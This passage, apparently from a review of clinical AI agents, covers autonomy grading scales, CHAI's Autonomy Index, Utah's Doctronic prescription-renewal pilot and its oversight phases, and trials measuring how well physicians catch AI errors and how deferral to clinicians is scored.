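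Liu and Liu grade each task and action within a particular workflow. The same model might send appointment reminders without asking (A3), draft renewals for signature (A2) and only explain what a change of dose would involve (A0). If the hospital removes the signature step, the grade for renewals rises to A3 even though the model hasn't changed. A vendor that advertises an "A3 model" therefore hasn't specified what the model may do in a particular hospital without asking.

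Liu and Liu consider A1 or A2 a reasonable permanent choice for some tasks, so hospitals don't have to move up the scale. For each task, they want a written record of the agent's permissions and operating conditions, along with a safety case that justifies the agent's authority with evidence from that deployment. They have not shown that different evaluators would assign the same grades, and they call for independent researchers to test this.

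### Why "level 3" can mean opposite things

Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy*, use a four-level scale for a different purpose, to match tests to what a language model is allowed to do. At L0 the model explains what an MRI scan is. At L1 it extracts a list of drugs from a discharge note, at L2 it advises whether a patient should have an MRI, and at L3 it gathers earlier results, drafts the order and queues it for a clinician's signature. Evaluators should check facts at L0 and L1, add tests of reasoning and confidence at L2, and add tests of tool use and record-keeping at L3. Each level keeps the risks of the levels below it, so an L3 agent that drafts orders perfectly can still fail because it invents facts.

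The highest level on this scale, L3, corresponds roughly to A2, since a person still approves each order. The scale has no level for an agent that sends prescriptions by itself. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* instead uses level 3 for the point where software moves from giving advice to carrying out delegated actions. A "level 3" agent may therefore need a person's approval before it acts, or it may not. The L0 to L3 scale is more useful for planning tests, but the A0 to A4 scale is more useful for comparing authority because it explicitly separates these two cases.

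### Turning authority into numbers

Two agents with the same grade can still differ greatly in how much control clinicians keep. Five measurements help tell them apart. One concerns deferral, or passing a case from the agent to a clinician, which many documents call escalation.

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Case-specific approval | Actions that a person approved individually ÷ all actions | Harmless actions can outnumber the dangerous ones |
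| Actions outside the permitted scope | Count of attempts, with blocked and completed ones separate | Zero may only mean that no case tested the limits |
| Correct deferral | Cases deferred that needed a clinician ÷ all cases that needed one | An agent that defers everything scores 100% |
| Time to stop | Time from the stop command to the agent's last action | An average hides the slowest stop |
| Reversibility | Actions that staff can still undo ÷ all actions | The answer changes with time |

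In the earlier example of an emergency department, the agent took 12 actions per patient, and doctors approved only the scan, the prescription and the admission. These three were 25% of its actions but included those most likely to cause harm. If doctors had instead approved three searches of the patient's record, the share would still have been 25%, but patients would have had almost no protection. Evaluators should therefore report approval separately for high-risk actions. Baydili and colleagues add that human oversight matters most when it comes before an irreversible action, rather than as a nominal review at the end.

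An agent's action can be reversed only for a limited time. If a pharmacy dispenses tablets two hours after receiving the prescription, a doctor who reviews it within an hour can cancel it, but one who reviews it a week later can only tell the patient to stop taking the tablets. The time it takes to stop an agent matters most when the agent works fast. An agent that sends 30 prescriptions an hour and takes ten minutes to stop will send five more after somebody has noticed a problem. Hospitals can measure the stopping time with drills, including at night, when fewer people on duty know how to stop the agent.

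### The Autonomy Index

The *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an American coalition of health systems and technology companies, defines an Autonomy Index that measures how much of a task an agent does alone. The index is the number of steps the agent completes correctly without human intervention, divided by the number of steps that experts say the task requires. The agent must also stay within its permissions. Experts can accept several ways of doing the task.

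Suppose a renewal has ten steps, the last of which is deciding to renew and sending the prescription. A clinic handles 100 renewals with an agent that always completes the first nine steps correctly, and a physician makes the final decision. The index is 900 ÷ 1,000, or 0.90. The clinic then lets the agent make the final decision for another 100 renewals. The agent sends 97 suitable prescriptions and three unsuitable ones, which raises the index to 997 ÷ 1,000, or 0.997. The agent is no better, but three patients have received unsuitable prescriptions that a physician could have stopped before.

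The higher value therefore means that the clinic has delegated more work, not that it controls that work better. An agent that rightly recognises a complicated patient and calls a physician leaves more steps to a human, which lowers its index unless the experts counted the deferral as a correct step. The index also weights every step equally, so confirming the patient's name counts as much as sending the drug.

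CHAI sets no pass mark for the index and recommends reporting unsafe, unauthorised and incorrect steps separately. These counts are more useful to a hospital than the index. The index is better suited to estimating how much work an agent will save staff, once the agent's safety is established.

### What Utah allowed Doctronic to do

Utah is testing how to transfer authority to an AI agent in stages. Doctronic, a health technology company, runs the agent, which renews existing prescriptions. The parties signed the contract in October 2025, and the state announced the pilot on 6 January 2026. The contract is published as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026).

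According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office can suspend rules only if the agency that regulates the profession agrees. In this case, the state's licensing division promised not to enforce certain rules against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to the contract. The promise also covers a physician whose only role in a renewal is to be its named prescriber, and patients keep their right to sue.

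The agent may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days but may not start a drug or change a treatment plan. The patient proves their identity and photographs the label on the bottle. The agent compares the label with pharmacies' dispensing records in the Surescripts network and asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent changes in health. It then approves the renewal or defers to a physician. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician at any time.

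The contract's drug list has 192 entries, including contraceptives, blood thinners and treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) says the list excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion is loose, since the list includes metformin, for which the memo says kidney tests matter, and several statins, for which it says liver tests matter.

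Physicians approve every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. The contract counts patients across the whole list of 192 drugs, not decisions in each drug class, so the 250 might include only one or two who take any particular drug and none who take the rarest ones. Good results for common blood pressure tablets could therefore allow unsupervised renewals of a drug whose renewals physicians had never reviewed.

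Two later Utah pilots, Legion's and Nolla's, have numerical conditions that Doctronic's contract lacks. The Utah Department of Commerce describes the conditions for Legion, whose agent must defer patients with signs of suicidality or mania. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes the conditions for Nolla, whose agent writes first prescriptions for acne.

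| Pilot | Approval before sending | Review of every case afterwards | Later review | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% a month | Measures named, but no pass mark |
| Legion | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Monthly random sample | Over 98% agreement with physicians, then over 99% |
| Nolla | First 100 patients, by two physicians | Up to 500 patients | 10% a month | 95% agreement, no serious adverse events, written state approval |

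On the five-grade scale, all three pilots begin at A2 and move to A3 when the agent starts sending prescriptions before a physician has seen them. Reviewing every case afterwards helps the state find errors, but the agent is still at A3 because the patient may already have the drug.

The conditions are also less demanding than they look. Legion's first condition permits four disagreements in 250 requests, which is compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to about 4%. If none of Nolla's first 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as 3% by the rule of three.

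### What the early results show

Relevant evidence on renewals began with the pilot. Before that, Doctronic cited its own study of 500 urgent-care video visits, in which its treatment plans matched clinicians' plans in 99.2% of cases. That study gives little reason to trust the agent with renewals, because urgent care is a different task from renewing a drug someone has taken for years.

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarises five months of results released by the state. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The agent deferred the remaining 28% of cases, and physicians considered 31% of those deferrals overcautious. Out of every 100 requests, that is roughly:

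| | Physician would renew | Physician wanted more information or agreed with the deferral |
|---|---|---|
| Agent recommended renewal | 66 | 6 |
| Agent deferred | 9 | 19 |

In the reviewers' opinion, about 25 requests in 100 therefore needed a physician, and the agent deferred 19 of them, or about three quarters. This figure is lower than 91% and more relevant to whether the agent can work alone, since nobody would stop the other six renewals if it did. Many of the six may have been harmless. According to the office's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, nobody had reported a serious safety incident after about three months, and Doctronic rated the risk in the disagreements as minor to moderate at most.

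Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives a higher figure, 97%, which is the share of recommended renewals that at least one of two physicians approved. The second physician reviewed a case only when the first wanted more information. This biases the figure upwards, as rechecking only an agent's diagnostic mismatches does. The earlier figure, 91%, would not meet the conditions for either Legion or Nolla, while 97% would meet Nolla's. A state that makes an agent's authority depend on agreement therefore has to define agreement before it sees the results.

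Fierce Healthcare also notes that the sample was small and that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. According to slides from the State of Utah, reviewers agree with the agent as often as they agree with each other, and an independent evaluation has begun.

A more serious weakness of agreement as evidence is that the reviewers judged each renewal on the information the agent had gathered. If a patient doesn't mention a new diagnosis of kidney disease and the agent can't see the hospital record, the physician and the agent may agree on an unsafe renewal. The American College of Physicians wrote to the chair of Utah's medical board that agreement rates alone don't establish that the tool is safe for independent use. That seems right, because information the agent fails to gather is also missing from the physician's review.

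### How the state can narrow, withdraw or widen authority

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected to the pilot and asked for its suspension in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. Officials refused in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), arguing that a physician was still approving every renewal. This is a fair defence of the first phase, but it doesn't answer the board's concern about later phases.

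The contract allows the office to end the pilot at any time and for any reason, and Doctronic must report every month. The state can also narrow the agent's authority without ending it. In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed different limits for different drugs:

- Doctronic should remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the list.
- Before each renewal of the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, the agent should ask about bleeding, interacting drugs and planned procedures, and defer to a physician if any answer is yes. Patients should also have up-to-date laboratory results and regular visits to a physician.
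- The agent should never renew a short course of steroids by itself.
- Patients taking chlorthalidone, a diuretic, should have a blood test within 30 days of the first renewal and see a physician at about 90 days.

The state later reported in its slides that one drug had come off the list and that Doctronic had clarified its process for others. The removed drug is presumably flecainide, and Fierce Healthcare puts the list at 191 drugs. The changes followed objections from clinicians rather than injuries, as they should in such a system, but they also suggest that the original review of the list was not strict enough.

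The memo is less strict about medical records. It acknowledges that a full record is most useful in long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers. One option was to require either access to the patient's record or a free video visit. The office instead recommended that Doctronic offer both and document why a patient declines. It reasoned that a strict rule would exclude people without a regular doctor, about 22% of Utah's adults by one estimate, and that Utah pharmacists can already give emergency refills without consulting the prescriber. The case against the strict rule is weaker than the memo suggests, because a pharmacist speaks to the patient face to face and may know their history, and because the free visit would have given patients without a regular doctor a way to qualify.

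Widening the agent's authority should depend on the same kind of evidence, but the plans for doing so are less clear. Seven months after launch, the pilot was still in its first phase. Doctronic's co-chief executive Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could adjust the agent to approve more renewals, because physicians had found some deferrals overcautious. An adjusted agent would probably also approve more of the renewals that physicians would have questioned, so the earlier results would no longer apply to it. The article also describes the second phase as a review of 10% of cases, but the contract requires review of every decision for the next 1,000 patients. Unless the state has amended the contract in writing, the contract's stricter rule applies.

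Meanwhile, Utah has given other agents new tasks. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the state had four such pilots by 9 October, from Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI. Nolla's agent can start a patient on a drug, which Doctronic's cannot. Doctronic's published results do not support giving Nolla's agent this authority, because they come from a different agent doing a different task, in a phase when physicians approved everything first. Doctronic's 12-month term ran until late October 2026, and the contract allows one extension of up to a year.

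### Oversight after approval ends

Once physicians review only a sample of cases, the size of the sample determines how soon they notice a problem. Suppose an agent sends 1,000 renewals a month and ten of them are unsafe. A random 5% sample will miss all ten about 60% of the time, and a 10% sample will miss them about 35% of the time. With the 5% sample, physicians would need six months to have a 95% chance of finding even one unsafe renewal, assuming they recognise it, and by then the agent will have sent 60. Reviewing more of the renewals for high-risk drugs and fewer of the others would find serious problems sooner for the same effort.

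Sampling also needs support from other signals. Dinc and Ardic (2026), in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, recommend tracking how often clinicians override the agent, along with unusual patterns of action and differences between patient groups. A falling override rate is ambiguous, however, because the agent may have improved or clinicians may have stopped checking.

Vendors may also change an agent after a hospital or state has approved it. Stanford researcher Michelle Mello, cited by TechTarget, warns that such changes may receive less scrutiny than the original system. A hospital can guard against this by granting authority to a specific version and returning the agent to A2 whenever the model, instructions or drug list changes. Liu and Liu also propose that hospitals downgrade or suspend an action when the conditions that justified it no longer hold. CHAI's *Agentic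 AI — Unified T&E Framework* treats delegated authority as something to control before and during use.

### What professional bodies and the law require

In October 2026, the American Medical Association published a framework for agentic AI that makes clinical authority conditional on evidence and sets out four questions to guide liability and licensing (Bruce, 2026, *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence*). The framework is professional guidance and does not bind hospitals or vendors. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* finds that existing frameworks don't specify how oversight should increase as agents gain autonomy.

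The European Union's AI Act is more specific. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, ignore or reverse their output, and stop them. Those people must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply to AI in medical devices. The Act as passed in 2024 applies them from August 2027, and the European Commission has since proposed a further delay.

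In the United States, software that advises clinicians can be exempt from medical device regulation if, among other conditions, the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. An agent that renews prescriptions without a clinician does not seem to qualify, because nobody reviews the recommendation before it takes effect.

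Utah can suspend its own rules but not federal law, which still applies to Doctronic under the contract. The FDA has nevertheless signalled that it does not plan to intervene in Utah, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The agent's authority to prescribe therefore depends partly on the FDA's choice not to act, which the agency could reverse even if the pilot's results were good.

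## Testing whether human review works

A signature shows that somebody had the authority to stop an agent's action, but their ability to notice a mistake depends on the conditions they work in. A doctor with 20 seconds per order has no time to open the patient's record. A doctor who sees only the agent's summary can't tell what the agent didn't ask, which was the weakness of the physician reviews in Utah's prescription pilot. A junior doctor might have the time and the record but not know that a dose is too high for a patient with failing kidneys. A doctor who does know may still sign because the agent was right the last 200 times or because disagreeing means filling in a form.

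### Catch rate, wrongful override and review time

The catch rate is the share of the agent's errors that a reviewer finds and corrects. The wrongful override rate is the share of the agent's correct outputs that the reviewer changes. The tired reviewer described earlier, who corrected four of an agent's ten wrong diagnoses and changed six of its 90 correct ones, had a catch rate of 40% and a wrongful override rate of 6.7%. Neither rate means much alone, since a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. Review time runs from opening the case to the final decision, including time spent looking things up and making corrections.

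A hospital can't use its ordinary records to calculate the share of an agent's errors that reviewers catch, because nobody knows about the errors the reviewers missed. An evaluator therefore has to plant errors. After specialists confirm that a set of outputs is correct, the evaluator alters some of them, for example by raising a dose or deleting a necessary test, and mixes them with the unaltered ones. Reviewers know that such audits happen but not which cases are included, and the software holds back every order until the evaluator has checked it. Testing for omissions is as important as testing for wrong items, because most of the severe errors in the NOHARM benchmark were omissions.

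The evaluator should not count an error as caught if the reviewer notices a wrong drug but replaces it with another wrong drug. Swapping one suitable antibiotic for another is a matter of preference, so the evaluator should count it separately from wrongful overrides.

Planting more errors gives a more precise estimate of the catch rate, but reviewers must then check more outputs to keep the error rate realistic. If reviewers correct 28 of 40 planted errors, the catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to 82%. At a realistic error rate of 2%, those 40 errors would have to be spread over 2,000 outputs. Most experiments use far more errors per case, which saves time but may make reviewers more suspicious than on an ordinary shift.

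### Trials with deliberately wrong advice

Automation bias shows up in such tests as a low catch rate. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in how language models work and how to criticise their output. Each had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult diagnostic recommendations from GPT-4o. Half the physicians received the recommendations unaltered, while the other half received recommendations in which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases.

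Physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the leading diagnosis alone, it was 18.3 points. Using the advice was optional, and about 70% of participants in each group used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the errors didn't lower scores in the other three, the loss in the affected cases was about twice as large. But the gap may overstate automation bias, because the comparison group received correct advice on the same cases, which may have raised its scores. No group worked without AI, so the trial can't show how much the bad advice lowered physicians' scores compared with working alone.

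*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment with X-ray images that found a much larger effect. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms for suspicion of cancer, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
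|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

This study also lacked readings without suggestions, but it seems unlikely that trained radiologists would grade only a fifth of mammograms correctly unaided. Experience more than doubled the share of correct grades when the suggestion was wrong, but even the most experienced readers got most of those mammograms wrong. A hospital that assigns its most junior doctors to review an agent because their time is cheaper will probably catch fewer of the agent's errors.

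Explanations don't reliably protect clinicians from biased AI recommendations. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of AI second opinions, cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, even when shown with a visual explanation.

Warnings about particular cases look more promising. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested them with 72 physicians trained in AI in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Everyone saw ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations for six cases, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group also saw the model's general benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. The rating averaged the verdicts of three language models from different families. That group scored 7.6 points higher (interval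 1.4 to 13.9).

The physicians got both cues together, so the trial doesn't show which one helped. The result may also be too favourable because researchers inserted the errors. ChatGPT had not made these errors itself, and other models will probably flag them. Other models may share the mistakes that ChatGPT does make, in which case the light would stay green.

### What physicians do with natural errors

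Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested physicians' review of an AI assistant using errors that the system made on its own. The assistant, CORA, searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and answers with citations. Each of 46 dermatology physicians answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw CORA's answer and sources and could change their own answer. Because the first answers were recorded, this design separates what the physicians already knew from the effect of CORA's advice.

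Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and made 23 right ones wrong. By the usual standard that is a success, with almost five corrections for every new mistake.

The result looks different when CORA's answer is treated as the output and the physician as its reviewer. The published counts imply the following split of the 736 decisions:

| | Physician's final answer right | Physician's final answer wrong |
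|---|---|---|
| CORA right | 577 | 67 |
| CORA wrong | 31 | 61 |

CORA alone was right in 644 cases (87.5%), more often than the physicians were with its help. The physicians avoided 31 of its 92 errors, a catch rate of 34%. They answered wrongly in 67 of the 644 cases CORA got right, a wrongful override rate of 10.4%. In 61 of those 67, they had started with a wrong answer and kept it. "Override" is a loose term here because the physicians weren't asked to review CORA, and a different task might produce different rates. CORA also ran on an old model, Llama-4 Scout, and a stronger one would make fewer errors for a physician to catch.

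Physicians were more likely to accept CORA's answer when they thought a citation supported it, whether or not the answer was right. When physicians were wrong and CORA was right, they switched to its answer in 76.9% of cases if they thought a citation supported it, and in 34% if they thought none did. When they were right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no citation supported CORA's, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought one did. These last groups are small, and physicians already persuaded by CORA's answer may have been more inclined to read the citation as supporting it. Still, showing reviewers sources next to each recommendation could make them less likely to catch errors that come with a plausible reference.

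### The NOHARM study of 101 physicians

The 2026 version of NOHARM includes a randomised study of physicians who could use AI but did not have to. Wu and colleagues, the NOHARM researchers, recruited 101 board-certified generalists from across the United States, mostly in internal, family and emergency medicine. Each wrote management plans for six of the benchmark's cases, two under each of three conditions:

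- conventional resources, meaning internet searches and medical references but no AI tools
- a chat window with GPT-5.4, the strongest model under the study's instructions in April 2026
- any resource the physician liked, including commercial medical AI

The order of the conditions varied so that practice and fatigue would not favour one of them. There were 606 plans, 202 per condition. The benchmark's grading program marked them the same way it marked the language models' advice.

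Physicians scored significantly higher in both conditions that allowed AI, but still below many AI systems working alone, partly because some physicians never used the AI they had access to. Those who used it outscored those who didn't by more than the difference between the randomly assigned groups. That larger difference doesn't prove a larger benefit, because the physicians who chose to use AI may have been more diligent or had easier cases.

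Physicians who used the chat window sent an average of 1.8 messages per case, and sending more was not associated with a better plan. The transcripts of 222 of these chats contained many appropriate recommendations that the physicians then left out of their plans. Wu and colleagues calculated that if every physician had added all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to their own, the merged plans would have been better than both the physicians' plans and GPT-5.4's advice. The physicians and GPT-5.4 had therefore each made useful recommendations that the other missed.

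This calculation shows real potential but probably overstates it. Merging two plans can only add recommendations, which helps on a benchmark where most errors are omissions, but a patient would have to go through with the whole list. The strict grading program may also have penalised busy physicians for leaving out follow-up advice that they would give in person. Still, a simple override count doesn't reveal missing recommendations, even though a physician who drops a needed blood test from an agent's plan has changed a correct output just as much as one who crosses out the right drug.

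### Reviewing an agent's work after the conversation

In these studies physicians made the decision and consulted AI. An agent usually does the work first and a physician reviews it. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested that arrangement at Google in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*. Their guardrailed version of AMIE, the consultation system, interviews a patient by text but is not allowed to give a diagnosis or advice tailored to the patient. A second model checks each reply for such advice before the patient sees it. After the interview, the agent writes a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A physician later reads the note, message and full transcript on one screen, edits the note and message, and either sends the message or asks to speak to the patient.

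Actors played patients in 60 scenarios, repeating each one with AMIE, with an early-career primary care physician, and with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like AMIE, the clinicians were not allowed to give advice, a rule they were not used to. Twenty experienced physicians then reviewed the notes without knowing who had written them, and other physicians judged the results.

| | Guardrailed AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
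|---|---|---|---|
| Leading diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewer sent the message, edited or not | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Reviewer's edits improved the diagnoses | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

The third row is the most relevant to oversight. Reviewers improved the diagnoses in four of AMIE's 60 cases, made them worse in 13 and left their quality unchanged in 43. A split as uneven as 13 to four would arise by chance about one time in 20, so the damage is likely but not certain. Reviewers helped more with the weaker notes from early-career physicians, improving 12 of 60. Some edits shortened AMIE's notes by removing the reasoning behind its list of possible diagnoses. A judge could mark down these edits even though the patient would have received the same care.

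The judges considered the reviewer's final decision appropriate in only half of AMIE's cases. They objected mostly because the reviewer had not edited the note properly. Too little information was the problem in just 6.7% of cases. Showing reviewers the whole transcript was therefore not enough to produce good review.

Reviewing one of AMIE's cases took about 60% of the time a physician needs for a full text consultation, though the consultation times come from an earlier study. The 40% saving is less than a hospital might expect from an agent that conducts the entire interview. Reviewing AMIE's cases took slightly longer than reviewing those of the human groups because its notes were wordier. AMIE ran on the older Gemini 2.0 Flash. Nobody planted errors in its notes, so the study did not measure how many dangerous errors a reviewer would have stopped.

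### A safety net in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, reversed the roles by having a language model check clinicians. Clinicians had to click a button to run the first version of the tool. They used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. The second version, which uses GPT-4o, runs in the background as the clinician fills in the record. It shows a green tick if it finds nothing, a yellow bell for moderate concerns, and a red alert for serious ones. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert before going on, but may then leave everything as it was.

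*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared almost 40,000 visits to clinicians who either had or didn't have the second version of the tool. Independent physicians rated a sample of the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors when clinicians had the tool, or about one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

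To test whether clinicians acted on the alerts, Penda tracked how many visits ended with a red alert unresolved. For comparison, it ran the tool silently for clinicians without access and counted how many of their visits would have ended the same way. In the first month the two groups barely differed, even though Penda judged most of the alerts to be good. Managers then began showing clinicians their own figures and how they ranked against colleagues, and experienced users coached the others. Unresolved alerts fell substantially, which suggests that clinicians' response to the alerts depended on management as well as on the software. Over the study, the share of visits that triggered a red alert at all also fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, so they seem to have learned from it.

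Ranking clinicians on unresolved alerts gives them a reason to accept wrong ones. In the Kenyan study that Sivanathan and colleagues summarise, clinicians at least partly adopted 59% of the harmful advice, so they caught at most 41% of it. Coaching that raises agreement with right and wrong alerts alike could lower that share further, and only planted errors would reveal the drop.

The later randomised trial by Agweyu and colleagues found better decisions but no measurable change in patients' health. It also examined how clinicians responded to 1,000 red alerts. Experts rated about 92% of the alerts as mostly or definitely appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice completely in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%, and the experts considered their response justified in only 28.4%. The trial added no incentives to use the tool. Weak uptake of good advice may partly explain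 why patients' health did not measurably change. The alerts did not noticeably lengthen consultations, which lasted a median of 11 minutes in both groups.

### Supervision as work

Review takes effort that somebody has to schedule and pay for. *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* reports interviews with 25 German doctors and nurses, who expected checking and handling exceptions to add to their mental strain. They thought meaningful control depends on how the organisation arranges the work. The participants were volunteers, and many may never have used an agent, so their expectations help identify what to measure but don't provide the measurements.

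In their nursing review, El Arab and colleagues found time savings for single components but no established reduction in nurses' workload over a complete episode of care. That workload includes checking and correcting the agent's work and taking over cases it can't handle. None of the reports included a test of what happens after an AI-related error, such as who is held responsible and how the patient gets redress.

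Time saved can be misleading when reported alone. In an invented example, an agent drafts 40 discharge letters a day and saves five minutes of writing on each, or 200 minutes in total. Reviewers spend three minutes reading each draft and another ten minutes correcting each of four drafts, so the net saving is 40 minutes. If they cut their reading to one minute per draft, the apparent saving rises to 120 minutes, but more errors probably get through. A report of time saved should therefore include the catch rate from the same period.

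### Loss of skill

A reviewer's catch rate may also fall over the years if clinicians who rely on AI lose the ability to do the task themselves. Agweyu and colleagues raise this concern about their own tool and cite *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* by Budzyń and colleagues (2025). The study covered four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths on the screen during the examination. It compared colonoscopies that 19 highly experienced doctors did without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the 795 examinations before and 22.4% of the 648 after.

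The fall of six percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be chance, but the study was observational and had no comparison centres that went without AI, so something else that changed at the same time could be responsible. Critics pointed to the workload, since the centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, including those with AI, against 795 before. Tired or hurried doctors find fewer adenomas with or without software. In the later period, doctors using the software found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it before. Busier lists or healthier patients would explain that more easily than loss of skill alone, which would have to outweigh the software's help.

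The study tested how well people spot growths on a moving image, which is a different skill from noticing that an agent has left out a kidney test, so it is best read as a reason to keep measuring. To check whether reviewers are losing the second skill, a hospital can have them work through some cases without the agent every few months, record their workload, and compare their scores over time.

### Does review improve the result or spoil it?

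Some evidence suggests that human review is a real check on AI. Physicians rejected a third of CORA's wrong answers, the merged plans in NOHARM show that doctors think of things a strong model misses, and AMIE's reviewers often added instructions to seek more urgent care. Less experienced clinicians seem to gain most from working with AI. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's list of possible diagnoses helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and biased lists removed much of the gain.

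Other results suggest that human involvement can make a stronger system perform worse. CORA's answers and AMIE's diagnoses were both better before physicians worked on them. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, in which those with access to a language model scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which the AI gave its opinion either before or after the physician. In both cases, physicians working with the AI did better than those using conventional resources, but again did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

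The second reading will become more persuasive as agents improve, because a better agent leaves reviewers fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs to spoil. But almost all this evidence concerns average scores on written cases, which are a poor guide to whether review prevents serious harm. A reviewer who worsens 13 lists of possible diagnoses and stops one fatal prescription has lowered the agent's score but may have saved a life. None of these studies measured how often clinicians stop an agent's most dangerous orders, so a hospital has to plant some dangerous orders and count how many its clinicians stop.

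## Deciding which cases go to a clinician

If clinicians check every case, an agent saves them little time, and they will change some of its correct diagnoses to wrong ones. Deferral concentrates their effort on the cases where the agent is most likely to be wrong. The software gives each case a score, called a confidence signal, that should tend to be higher when the diagnosis is right. Cases that score at or above a chosen threshold stay with the agent, and the rest go to a clinician.

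Coverage is the share of cases the agent keeps. Retained accuracy is the share of those kept cases that it gets right:

coverage = kept cases ÷ all cases

retained accuracy = correct kept cases ÷ kept cases

A report needs both coverage and retained accuracy, because an agent that keeps only the ten easiest of 1,000 cases may get all ten right while leaving the other 990 to clinicians. At 100% coverage, retained accuracy equals ordinary accuracy. A plot of retained accuracy against coverage for every possible threshold shows how much accuracy a hospital loses as it leaves more cases to the agent. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) defines these measures formally and also counts accepted errors, the wrong answers that no clinician will see.

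The idea is much older than medical agents. *Answer or Defer?* (2026) traces it to Chow's reject option, which formalised the trade-off between making errors and declining to answer. Google DeepMind and Google Research later proposed CoDoC, which learns from past cases whether to rely on an image-reading AI or on clinicians (Google DeepMind, 2023). On stored mammograms from a UK screening programme, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual two readers and an arbitrator, without missing more cancers, and cut clinicians' workload by 66%.

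The share of cases that AI can handle without a clinician depends heavily on the patients. According to *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, the share of chest X-rays that AI systems handled without a radiologist ranged from 15.0% to 99.8%. It varied mainly with whether the images came from the general population or from people likely to be ill.

### Four ways to score confidence

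An image classifier produces a score with every image. A language-model agent ends with a phrase such as "acute appendicitis", so researchers have to construct a score. Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues (2026), in *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, compared three main kinds:

- **Token probability.** The model assigns a probability to each token it writes, and the score is the geometric mean of these. If a diagnosis has three tokens with probabilities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95, the score is the cube root of their product, or 0.88.
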